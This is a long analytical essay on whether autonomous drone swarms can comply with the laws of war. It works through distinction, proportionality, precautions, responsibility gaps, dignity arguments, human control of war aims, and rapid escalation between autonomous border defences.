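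Surrender has no single agreed signal either. According to the ICRC, the United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it. A drone pilot watching by camera faces some of the same ambiguity, but can wait to see what the soldier does next. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using a swarm that cannot recognise surrender might breach the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

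The law also bans weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects it cannot limit. The ICRC has doubts about swarms whose effects are predictable only statistically, so it concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably fall under this ban. This conclusion goes too far if it rests on probability alone. Artillery crews also know only roughly where a shell will land, and the law allows them to fire when the likely area of impact is small enough. The stronger objection to a machine-learning swarm is that nobody may know how likely its various effects are.

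### Proportionality

The Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people a blast would reach, but someone must still decide whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to three passers-by.

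A commander can make part of that decision before launch by setting a rule, for instance that no drone may strike a radar if anyone is within 100 metres of it. Drones might follow such a rule more consistently than a tired crew. But the value of the target can change. An enemy radar may matter a great deal before an air raid and very little once the aircraft have returned. A rule that allowed some civilian harm for the sake of the raid would allow too much after it.

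Some states, including Britain, France and Germany, measure the advantage from an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as several strikes on radars during an operation against one air defence system, but requires separate assessments for unrelated strikes. A commander therefore cannot justify a badly judged strike on one truck by pointing to everything else the swarm destroyed that hour. The expected harm also includes foreseeable indirect effects that a drone's sensors would not detect, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power.

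### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the Protocol lists what attackers must do to spare civilians. Delegates drew up the list at a conference held from 1974 to 1977. Before that, as Queguiner explains in the journal of the Red Cross movement, lawyers derived the duty from custom and from broad readings of older treaties. Each item allows a different amount of judgement before launch:

- Verify the target: attackers must do everything feasible to check that it is a military objective. They can do this in advance for a particular object, or for a class of objects that civilians do not use.
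- Choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum: this happens almost entirely before launch and includes the decision whether to use an autonomous weapon at all.
- Assess proportionality: a person can do this before launch if the target's value and surroundings are unlikely to change.
- Choose the least dangerous target: if several would bring a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that puts civilians at least risk. A person can rank known targets, but not those that a swarm has yet to discover.
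- Warn civilians: attackers must give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. A useful warning is difficult if nobody knows where the strikes will fall.
- Cancel or suspend the attack: this duty arises if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It can continue to apply after launch.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the Protocol does not demand every conceivable precaution. The ICRC nevertheless argues that an army's choice of weapon does not excuse its failure to take a precaution. If drones attack too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower weapon would have let an operator protect civilians, the commander may have been legally required to use the slower weapon.

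Article 57 addresses some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify who must cancel one. An engineer could argue that a drone which aborts on detecting a child fulfils the duty to cancel without a person. Such a feature would help, but the ICRC holds that technical features do not by themselves amount to taking all feasible precautions.

### Reviews of new weapons

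Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. People do this review long before a battle, so they have time to judge even a fast weapon. However, they consider the weapon's expected uses, not a particular attack. They might find a swarm lawful in open country but unlawful in towns, and the commander would still have to decide whether a valley with two farms counts as open country.

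The ICRC argues that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works, and that a change in how it selects or attacks targets requires a new review. With a swarm, it can be hard to tell when the weapon has changed. Legal approval of ten drones of one type does not necessarily cover a hundred, or a group with a second type added, because either change may alter how the group behaves.

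Article 36 does not bind states outside the Protocol. At the last session of the CCW's expert group in 2026, Turkey said that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

### An evacuation twenty minutes into an attack

Suppose a commander sends twelve drones over a valley for an hour to attack enemy supply trucks. The enemy uses civilian trucks, and scouts have seen no civilians in the valley for days. Twenty minutes after launch, families fleeing a nearby town drive into the valley in trucks of the same type. The ICRC warns of a nearly identical mistake, in which fleeing civilians trigger a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, introduces a collection of scenarios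 for working through such problems.

The drones strike one truck every five minutes. After the families arrive, half the trucks in the valley carry civilians. In the remaining 40 minutes the drones make eight strikes, and on average four hit families. This requires no malfunction, because the families' trucks match the target profile the commander approved.

| Duty after twenty minutes | With a link | Without a link |
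|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The operator can remove trucks from the target profile or require approval of each strike | The drones keep the profile they had at launch |
| Proportionality | The operator can call off strikes on soldiers who are driving close to families | Nobody can reassess a strike |
| Cancel or suspend | The operator must stop the attack once the families' presence is apparent | Nobody can stop the drones by radio |
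| Warn civilians | Staff can warn the families while the operator holds the drones back | Staff can only try to reach the families or block the road |

The duty to stop the attack begins when the families' presence in the valley becomes apparent, not when they enter it, and it falls on whoever can act on the information. An operator who sees children on the video must suspend the attack. An intelligence officer who hears about the evacuation by telephone must tell the commander, who must then order the stop. Even with a working link, the order protects the families only if it reaches all twelve drones.

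If there is no link and nobody knows about the families, no one has broken the duty to cancel, although the drones may kill four truckloads of civilians. The question is then whether the launch was lawful. If the army had been shelling the town that morning, the commander could have foreseen that people would flee. The ICRC says it is an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On that view, the launch would have been unlawful even if every family had taken a different road. If nobody could have foreseen the evacuation, the launch may have been lawful despite the result.

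The commander could also have chosen a shorter mission. With a 15-minute limit, the drones would have shut down before the families arrived. A 30-minute limit would have allowed two strikes after their arrival, with an expected loss of one truckload of civilians. The duty to choose means and methods carefully therefore matters most when nobody will be able to cancel the attack.

Even without a link, people can try to reach the convoy, ask local police to stop it, or send piloted aircraft to shoot down their own drones. According to Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, the defenders must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians, most notably by not placing military objects close to civilian ones. But under the Protocol, a violation by one side does not release the other from its obligations to civilians.

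### Whether the law binds only people

The case for human judgement begins with the duties that the laws of war impose on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. A machine cannot have legal duties, so a person must carry out the assessments that the law demands. To make those assessments, people must keep enough control over a weapon to know roughly what it will attack and to limit its targets.

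Few states dispute the starting point. The CCW's expert group considered it as a possible basis for consensus in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, although the group failed to agree on a report that year. The conclusion is vague, because "enough control" could mean a decision at launch or human approval of every strike. Commanders already rely on radars, fuses and subordinates for tasks that remain the commanders' responsibility. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out some technical tasks, provided people determine whether the attack is lawful.

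It is also doubtful that states regard a general duty of human control as part of existing law. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), includes "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair moved this phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests that at least some states would treat such a duty as new, though the chair's arrangement of a draft does not settle the law.

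Someone could object that only results should matter in law. If a swarm hits fewer civilians than human pilots do, civilians are better protected, no matter who selected the targets. The Protocol gives this objection some support, because its duty to choose the means of attack that minimise civilian harm could require a commander to use an autonomous weapon if that were the most discriminating weapon available.

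But the law judges an attacker's conduct as well as the results. A commander who fires blindly into a town has broken the law even if the fire happens to hit only tanks, while one who checks carefully may not have broken it if an unforeseeable mistake kills civilians. The Protocol refers to "expected" harm and "feasible" precautions, and both words concern what people knew and did at the time.

A good average is also weak evidence about a particular attack. Suppose piloted drones hit a civilian truck in 3% of strikes over many missions, and autonomous drones in 1%. A commander who knows that families will soon enter the valley cannot rely on the 1%, because half the strikes there may kill civilians. The objection therefore works against a rule that a person must always select each target, but not against the duty to judge each situation, which includes judging whether the weapon's record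 is relevant to it.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes wrongful harm and no one can fairly be blamed. The best-known version of this problem is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which considers an autonomous machine that commits what would be a war crime if a human soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what it will learn. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that armies should not use such machines.

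His argument applies best to machines that learn so much for themselves that nobody can explain their choices. Most weapons in the recent cases were simpler. If a commander orders a drone to attack trucks and it attacks every truck in a valley, the order explains the result quite well.

Many wrongful strikes would have an obvious culprit, such as a commander who ignored news of an evacuation or a manufacturer that hid a fault. Some accidents are nobody's fault even when people make every decision. The difficult cases are those in which a soldier would have been to blame, but a machine has taken the soldier's place. Suppose a drone attacks a truck with children clearly visible in the back. A soldier who did this could face trial, but the drone cannot, and the commander may have taken reasonable care before launching it, so there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible.

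Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that jamming widens the accountability gap. Blame then depends only on what people did before launch, and investigators may be unable to establish what the drone detected. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for deaths that nobody foresaw. He cites the Zaporizhzhia strike, but people sent that drone to a civilian petrol station, which makes blame easier to assign in that case than he suggests.

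When a group makes the decision, even the cause can be hard to identify. In the earlier missile launcher example, three drones that were each 70% sure attacked because their combined probability of 93% passed the 90% threshold. Courts often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular contribution. Without any one of the three reports, the combined probability would have been about 84%, and the group would not have attacked. By this test, each drone was a cause, although none would have attacked alone.

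If a fourth drone had also reported 70%, the combined probability would have been about 97%. Removing any one report would still leave 93%, so the attack would have gone ahead without it. The test would then identify no drone as a cause, although the four reports together would have produced the attack.

Several people contributed to this calculation. One company may have supplied the recognition software and another the method for combining results, while an officer set the threshold and a commander launched the group. Each may have acted sensibly given what the others promised. None of them intended to attack a family, and the data needed to tell whose part failed may have burned with the drones.

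### Who could answer for the harm

One reply, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz attributes to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, is that the commander who launches the weapon remains answerable. This avoids the puzzle about the four drones, because a court can ask whether the commander should have launched them all without knowing which report caused the strike. The commander also does not have to foresee exactly how the harm comes about, at least in civil law, where courts in negligence cases ask whether someone could have foreseen that kind of harm (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The unpredictability of an AI system is therefore part of the risk its user accepts.

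Criminal courts require more than carelessness to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, which would probably cover a commander who knew that families might arrive and launched anyway. It would not cover one who made an honest but poor estimate of the risk, so this reply closes only part of the gap.

The separate doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits drones badly because a drone cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent and nobody to punish. The doctrine still applies to the people involved. A general who knew that junior officers were launching drones into populated valleys without any checks could be liable for those officers' crimes.

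States are easier to hold responsible because they answer for what their armed forces do, whether or not a court can convict an individual. Under the Protocol, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it. If the launch into the valley was unlawful, the state is responsible even if investigators never discover which drone or which line of code failed. State responsibility is the strongest reply to the claim that nobody answers for a swarm, but it requires a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions, the state may owe the families nothing. Victims also often have no court where they can sue a foreign state.

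In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual intended them or acted recklessly. Victims would no longer have to prove a commander's state of mind, and states would have a reason to buy safer weapons. Blycha and colleagues, who write mainly about civilian AI, consider it an open question whether whoever deploys a swarm should be strictly liable (liable without fault). They worry that analogue legal processes could not trace the responsible party. This is less of a problem in war, where investigators may need to establish only whose army sent the drones. But existing law has no general rule making states strictly liable for such violations, and a rich state might treat compensation as a running cost.

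*Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, claims that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is plausible for blaming individuals but too strong for states, which can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled properly. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not reliably provide a person who deserves blame, because an operator who has two seconds to approve a strike from a blurred image can be charged but may not be at fault.

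### Approval of every strike under existing law

On the narrowest reading, the law requires people to comply with its existing rules but lets them choose how. Turkey takes this view. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the CCW experts that references to human judgement and control add no new standard and do not require constant direct control. It also accepts autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law suffices. Under this reading, people must still judge the attack before launch, take feasible precautions, and stop the attack if new information reaches someone who can stop it.

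The ICRC reads the same rules more strictly. A commander must ensure that any possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC limits this duty to changes that the commander could reasonably foresee, so it does not require a certainty that no weapon offers. This reading could allow autonomous attacks on tanks, radars and warships away from civilians, but almost none on people. The ICRC also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. It describes these rules as additional to existing law, which implies that current law does not already contain them in that form.

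Under a still stricter reading, each strike is an attack and the person verifying the target must know exactly which object the weapon will hit, so someone would have to approve every strike. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the CCW talks raised the related question of whether lawful use always needs human control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise that control beforehand.

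Existing treaties count against the strictest reading, under which the law requires human approval of every strike. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but no such treaty bans anti-vehicle mines, which explode without anyone's approval. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and meets other conditions. Under the strictest reading, the states that negotiated these rules would have been regulating weapons that were already unlawful.

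Turkey's reading and the ICRC's could each require a person to approve a particular strike, but not every strike, because what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances. If a commander can keep a link to the drones, knows that soldiers and families are driving the same kind of truck, and can tell them apart only by having someone look, someone should look at each truck before a drone attacks it. A sound decision at launch may be enough when the targets are tanks in an empty desert.

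## Whether a weapon that made no errors would still need human oversight

The argument from error weakens as weapons improve, so a thought experiment can help show what else supports human oversight. Suppose an army has an autonomous force that never mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, never misses and never misreads an order. In a battle for a town of 10,000 people, the best human force would kill 40 civilians, and the autonomous force would kill 10. Those 10 deaths would be foreseen harm that the rule of proportionality allows, rather than errors.

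A force that made no errors would leave little room for a responsibility gap, since it would do no wrongful harm for anyone to answer for. Any remaining objection has to hold even though the force would kill fewer people. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins call such objections deontological, meaning they count against a weapon even if it produces the best results.

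The same paper distinguishes three kinds of mistake in war. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake. One who reacts a moment too late makes a practical mistake, and one who knows all the facts but gives too little weight to the lives of passers-by makes a moral mistake. Testers could in principle confirm that a weapon identifies objects correctly and hits what it aims at, but they could hardly confirm that it always weighs lives correctly, because experienced commanders who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a strike is justified. In practice, a claim that a weapon makes no errors would cover only facts and execution, and people would still have to decide how much civilian harm it may cause. The case against oversight would be strongest if the force's moral judgements also matched those of the best human commander.

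### The case for removing people

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that unmanned systems may eventually act more ethically on the battlefield than people do. He is the best-known advocate of such weapons. To reduce civilian deaths, they would only have to be better than the soldiers they replaced.

Christof Heyns, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, accepted much of this reasoning in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He wrote that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear. They do not rape, and they would torture only if someone programmed them to. A robot can also move closer to an unknown figure and fire only if the figure fires first, while a frightened soldier may shoot to stay alive.

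If machines can save lives in this way, withholding them may itself be wrong. Arkin (2016), in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, writes of a possible "moral imperative" to use them, and compares it with Human Rights Watch's view of precision-guided munitions in towns. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An army should use the means that harm civilians least, as long as they achieve the same legitimate aim.
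2. The autonomous force harms fewer civilians than any force in which people decide on strikes.
3. Nothing about the way it kills is wrong enough to outweigh the lives it saves.
4. The army should therefore use it and keep people out of its decisions on strikes.

Arkin himself proposes using such weapons only on special missions, such as clearing rooms, fighting snipers or guarding a perimeter, and in high-intensity wars between states.

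The comparison also leaves out an arrangement in which the machine proposes strikes and a person can refuse them. A person who can only refuse strikes cannot add a wrongful one, so the civilian toll from the army's own strikes would probably stay at 10 or fall. However, the person would have no errors to catch, since the force makes none, and waiting for an answer could let the enemy escape or shoot first. The survival of more enemy soldiers, and whatever they did next, may be a serious drawback, but a comparison between machines and human soldiers does not measure it.

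Some defenders of autonomous weapons do not rely on counting lives. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that armies may use these weapons even if, as just war theory usually assumes, people's rights limit what an army may do to achieve a better overall outcome.

A related argument is that armies should not expose their own soldiers to unnecessary risk. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends remotely piloted drones in a just war on this ground, according to Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). The argument gives less reason to remove the pilots, who may be far from the fighting, although drone pilots in Ukraine are prime targets. Removing pilots would also spare them the strain of the work. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe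 pilots' fatigue, emotional distress and trauma from watching people die in high definition. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would count that relief as a loss, because they think killing should weigh on someone.

### Dignity

Heyns granted, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might obey the law and save lives on average. He still asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines determine whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them. The philosopher Peter Asaro and Human Rights Watch have made similar arguments, which share roughly these steps:

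1. Killing respects a person's dignity only if someone first weighs the value of that person's life.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can weigh it.
3. A machine lacks this understanding and, in Human Rights Watch's words, reduces people to "data points".
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody else weighs that person's life.
5. The weapon therefore violates the dignity of everyone it kills, including enemy soldiers.

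Heyns said, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

Asaro adds that a death is arbitrary if no human decided on it. Skerker and colleagues describe him as holding that due process includes a right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding. This argument fits policing better than war, since an enemy soldier under lawful attack gets no hearing from a human gunner either. Some of Heyns's harshest criticism is also about policing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as calling the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

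Artillery is a difficult case for the dignity argument. A gun crew that shells a trench several kilometres away does not know who is in it, so nobody weighs their individual lives. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a headquarters may consider roughly how many people will die, but not the life of each person inside. If every victim is entitled to individual consideration, these weapons violate dignity too, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

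Heyns's wording allows a weaker requirement. He wants "a human being somewhere" to make the decision to use lethal force and to accept responsibility for each life lost. The gun crew and the missile officer can meet it. So can a commander who studies a column of enemy tanks, estimates how many people an attack will kill and sends an autonomous force against it. The argument therefore rules out either artillery as well or only careless launches.

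Mines seem to support the dignity argument, since nobody considers the victim at all, and Heyns counts this among the reasons why states banned landmines. But mines also endanger civilians, which might explain the ban by itself. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), by Robert Sparrow, mentions mines in a marked field, behind a fence that keeps civilians out. Anyone who thinks it is still wrong to kill soldiers with these mines probably accepts something like the dignity argument.

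In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have acknowledged, at least in limited settings, but he still thinks something is wrong with it. He argues that an attacker must relate to the enemy as a person, and that a robot breaks this relationship when it selects the target. As Sparrow acknowledges, however, it is unclear how a robot could come between two people in this way unless it were a moral agent itself.

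Skerker and colleagues offer another explanation of why a missile officer differs from an autonomous weapon. They argue that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other, but only to people who can understand and bear duties, so they cannot give it up to a machine. A commander who may kill also cannot pass that permission to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. The missile officer chooses the target himself and can grapple with what he has done, however far away it is.

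Skerker and colleagues concede that a simple autonomous weapon is only the means by which a person kills. Their account therefore seems to imply, oddly, that using a mine that cannot tell a soldier from a child is consistent with the agreement between soldiers, while using a weapon that recognises every surrender breaks it. They also take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save.

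The people whose dignity is at stake may not want this protection. In the imagined town, each resident faces a 4 in 1,000 risk of death from the human force and a 1 in 1,000 risk from the autonomous force. A resident could reasonably choose the lower risk, even if it meant a machine might kill her. An enemy soldier might make the same choice, because he could surrender more safely to a weapon that always recognises surrender than to a human opponent. These preferences do not refute the dignity argument, because preferring the smaller of two threats does not make it acceptable. But it is hard to justify quadrupling people's risk of death to spare them an indignity they would rather accept.

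The argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* depends less on what victims prefer. It holds that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who inflict it as well as its targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse and erode moral restraint. This is partly a prediction about how armies change, so evidence could support or refute it. If restraint did erode, an army might fight more often and kill more civilians overall, despite killing fewer in each battle.

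Under some accounts of dignity, a force that made no errors would respect human dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes, as a basic standard, that attacks in a just war must be militarily necessary, respect the principle of distinction and minimize incidental harm to noncombatants. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, whatever happens inside it. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right. Dignity gives armies a reason to think hard before launching a weapon, but not a clear reason to have a human approve each of its strikes.

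### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser based an objection to autonomous weapons on the motives behind a killing. Suppose a soldier attacks only lawful targets but does so because he enjoys killing. Many people would say that he acts wrongly, even though an observer could not tell his attacks from those of a conscientious soldier. If they are right, the morality of killing depends partly on the reasons for it. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines presumably lack. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot kill for the right reason, however good its choices are.

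Skerker and colleagues admit that a machine without reasons cannot have bad ones either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that such a weapon is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably but not certainly act for the right reason. On this view, only ideal soldiers would be better, and the machine might be preferable even to them if it saved more lives.

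This conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that soldiers carry out 90 of every 100 killings for good reasons and ten out of hatred, while a machine would carry out all 100 for no reason. Judged by motives alone, the soldiers do better if killing for no reason is more than a tenth as bad as killing out of hatred. The objection is therefore harder to dismiss than it first appears, but it still requires an explanation of why a missing motive should matter more than the 30 civilians whom the autonomous force would spare.

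Only the people who fire the gun have reasons for an artillery attack. A commander can also have good reasons for launching an autonomous force, so defenders of the objection must explain why these are not enough. They can answer that a shell lands where a person aimed it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target. This answer is fair if the force could attack almost anyone in the town, but weaker if the commander sends it against all the tanks in a valley, because the commander's reason then applies to every tank it hits. Mines are worse in this respect, because the reason for laying one may have disappeared by the time someone steps on it. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the whole 2015 argument as unsound.

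Skerker and colleagues instead emphasise the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. Their argument therefore does not depend on how many soldiers are hateful, but a capacity that nobody uses does little for the victim. A resident of the town would be unlikely to accept four times the risk of death for its sake. The capacity matters more to an enemy soldier if it sometimes leads the person holding the weapon not to fire.

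### Mercy

The law permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not oblige them to. A drone pilot who sees an enemy driver asleep beside his truck, far from the front, may decide to leave him alone. The autonomous force would kill him if its orders covered him. This would not be an error, so greater accuracy would not answer the objection that the force removes the chance to spare him.

Heyns feared that machines designed always to meet the minimum standard expected of soldiers would be unable to exceed it, while people sometimes show "grace and compassion". Skerker and colleagues treat the ability to forgo a right as part of moral maturity. In their example, a landlord has the right to evict a tenant for unpaid rent but waits because the tenant has become seriously ill.

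Engineers could program the force to show some restraint, for instance by disabling trucks without killing the drivers. Heyns accepts that future robots may cause fewer unnecessary deaths by using less lethal force. Such rules might save more lives than the occasional kindness of pilots. However, engineers have to describe the cases in advance, and an enemy who learned that the force never attacks sleeping men would tell his soldiers to lie down. A person can show mercy in a case that nobody foresaw, but may also be cruel.

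The value of mercy depends on how often soldiers show it. Suppose that an autonomous force would kill 1,000 enemy soldiers, and that human pilots would have spared 2% of them. Removing the pilots would then lead to 20 more deaths, compared with the 30 civilians the force saves in the imagined town. If the pilots would have spared 5%, removing them would lead to 50 more deaths. Some of the spared soldiers might later kill others, which would reduce the number of lives that mercy saves overall. Reliable figures would be hard to collect, because a pilot who decides not to fire may leave no record of the decision.

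Mercy towards a particular person also requires someone to see that person. An artillery crew cannot spare a driver it does not know about, and a mine explodes no matter who triggers it. The officer who launches a cruise missile can call off the attack but does not see the people inside the building. If an autonomous force replaced only these weapons, little mercy would be lost, and well-chosen rules might add some. More would be lost if it replaced pilots who watch individual soldiers by camera. The argument therefore supports letting people refuse strikes where they are already watching, at least if the delay is tolerable. An enemy soldier who cared only about survival would prefer whichever force was less likely to kill him, taking into account the chance of mercy.

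### Choosing the aim

Whether a force has made an error depends on what it was ordered to do. If the order is to destroy enemy supply trucks in a valley, sensors can establish which objects are trucks, but not whether destroying them is worth another week of war. The Blog of the APA article similarly argues that the autonomous weapons of the near future "inherit their goals from us", whereas moral autonomy would require them to choose their own guiding principles and goals. Heyns described people as part of a "wider loop", in which they program a weapon's ultimate goals and decide when to activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it.

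This leads to an argument for oversight that does not rest on dignity:

1. An order sets an aim and limits, such as an area, a period and an acceptable level of civilian harm.
2. Carrying out the order perfectly does not show that the aim is worth pursuing.
3. Events can change which aims are worth pursuing, often in ways that the order did not anticipate.
4. People must therefore choose the aim, revise it and decide when to end the fighting.

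Suppose an autonomous force has been ordered to destroy the trucks supplying an enemy offensive. On the third day, the enemy offers to withdraw if it can take its vehicles home. The departing trucks remain lawful targets until a ceasefire begins, so the force may ruin the offer by destroying twelve of them, exactly as ordered. Even though nothing has malfunctioned, the order no longer serves its purpose, and someone with authority over it has to change it.

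A careful commander might have included an exception for withdrawals. But no order can cover every possible offer, and accepting an offer means deciding what to give up for peace.

Showing that *people* must make this decision requires a further argument. A machine with excellent judgement might choose better aims than many governments, which have often started needless wars and prolonged them. But disputes about war aims are largely about what people value and how much they would sacrifice. Greater accuracy cannot settle them, although a machine could show people the likely consequences of each choice. The people who bear those consequences can also argue with a government and, in some countries, vote it out. This reply assumes only that they should have a say, and they may still choose badly. If they choose a cruel aim, a force that makes no errors will pursue it with the same precision,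 so being able to change the aim becomes more important.

Approving every strike would not ensure that a human stopped the force in time. In a month-long campaign with 2,000 strikes, an operator could correctly confirm that each target was a military truck without ever hearing about an enemy offer to withdraw. A commander who reviewed the campaign's aim every morning, and again whenever the enemy made an offer, might make 40 decisions and would be better placed to stop the force in time.

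The commander needs current information, the authority to change the order and a way to reach the force. If the link might fail, putting an expiry time on the order offers some protection. Suppose the force stops fighting unless someone renews its order every six hours. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment and nobody can reach the force, the fighting will continue for three hours on average and six at most. A shorter period reduces this danger but makes it easier for the enemy to halt the force by jamming the renewals.

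Unlike the dignity argument, this one leads to judgments about existing weapons that most people would largely share. An artillery crew can cease fire when ordered, and a cruise missile is in the air so briefly that the purpose of the strike will seldom change before it lands. A mine can kill years after a peace treaty, even if it recognises soldiers perfectly. Residents of the town can also have both the force that puts them at lower risk and a commander who can stop it.

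A few strikes would still need human approval because they could change the course of the war. A general who is negotiating a withdrawal may be a lawful target, but killing him could end the talks. Before the fighting starts, a government can reserve decisions about such targets for itself and let the force attack others, such as trucks, without approval.

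## Escalation and political control of autonomous forces

A government that sets its war aims itself can still lose control of an autonomous force. Its weapons might exchange fire with the enemy's so quickly that a minor incident becomes a war before anyone can stop it. They might also carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, such as an order to seize the parliament. Both dangers can arise even when the weapons work as designed, so better engineering alone will not remove them.

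### A border incident in fifteen minutes

Suppose two states, North and South, dispute a strip of land 400 metres wide. Each state's maps show the strip on its own side. Each guards the border with autonomous weapons, under rules its generals consider defensive. A drone from North flies into the strip on a routine patrol.

| Time | Event | Rule that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | North's drone enters the strip | Patrol as far as the border |
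| 0:20 | South's gun shoots it down | Shoot down any armed drone that crosses the border |
| 1:00 | North's other drones destroy the gun and kill three of its crew | Destroy any weapon that fires on a patrol |
| 2:30 | South's missiles hit the drones' airfield | If an attack kills soldiers, strike the base it came from |
| 4:00 | North sends 200 drones against South's missile launchers | If an airfield is hit, destroy the launchers before they fire again |
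| 15:00 | The two leaders speak by telephone | None |

Every weapon worked as designed, and neither government decided to start a war. The governments did choose the rules, and each rule looks reasonable as a response to the step before it. But half the steps depended on the other side's secret rules, so neither government could have predicted the sequence.

An exchange like this gets out of control if the replies grow and many of them come before the leaders can talk. Suppose each reply does r times as much damage as the attack that provoked it. The nth reply then does rⁿ times as much damage as the first attack. If r is 1.2 and a reply follows every 30 seconds, the thirtieth reply comes after 15 minutes and does about 237 times as much damage as the first attack.

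Retaliation can escalate even if both sides intend only to match the damage they suffered. An army knows all of its own losses but may detect only five-sixths of the damage it does to the enemy. If it keeps firing until the damage it can see equals its own losses, it will have done 1.2 times as much damage as it suffered.

If human staffs needed six hours to prepare each reply, the leaders could speak to each other before the first one. Speed therefore removes the pause in which someone could hold the replies back, though it doesn't make the replies grow. But a pause doesn't guarantee peace, since European governments had weeks to confer in the summer of 1914 and still went to war.

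### The 2010 crash and the 1983 alarm

Trading programs have already interacted in this way. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones share index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon.

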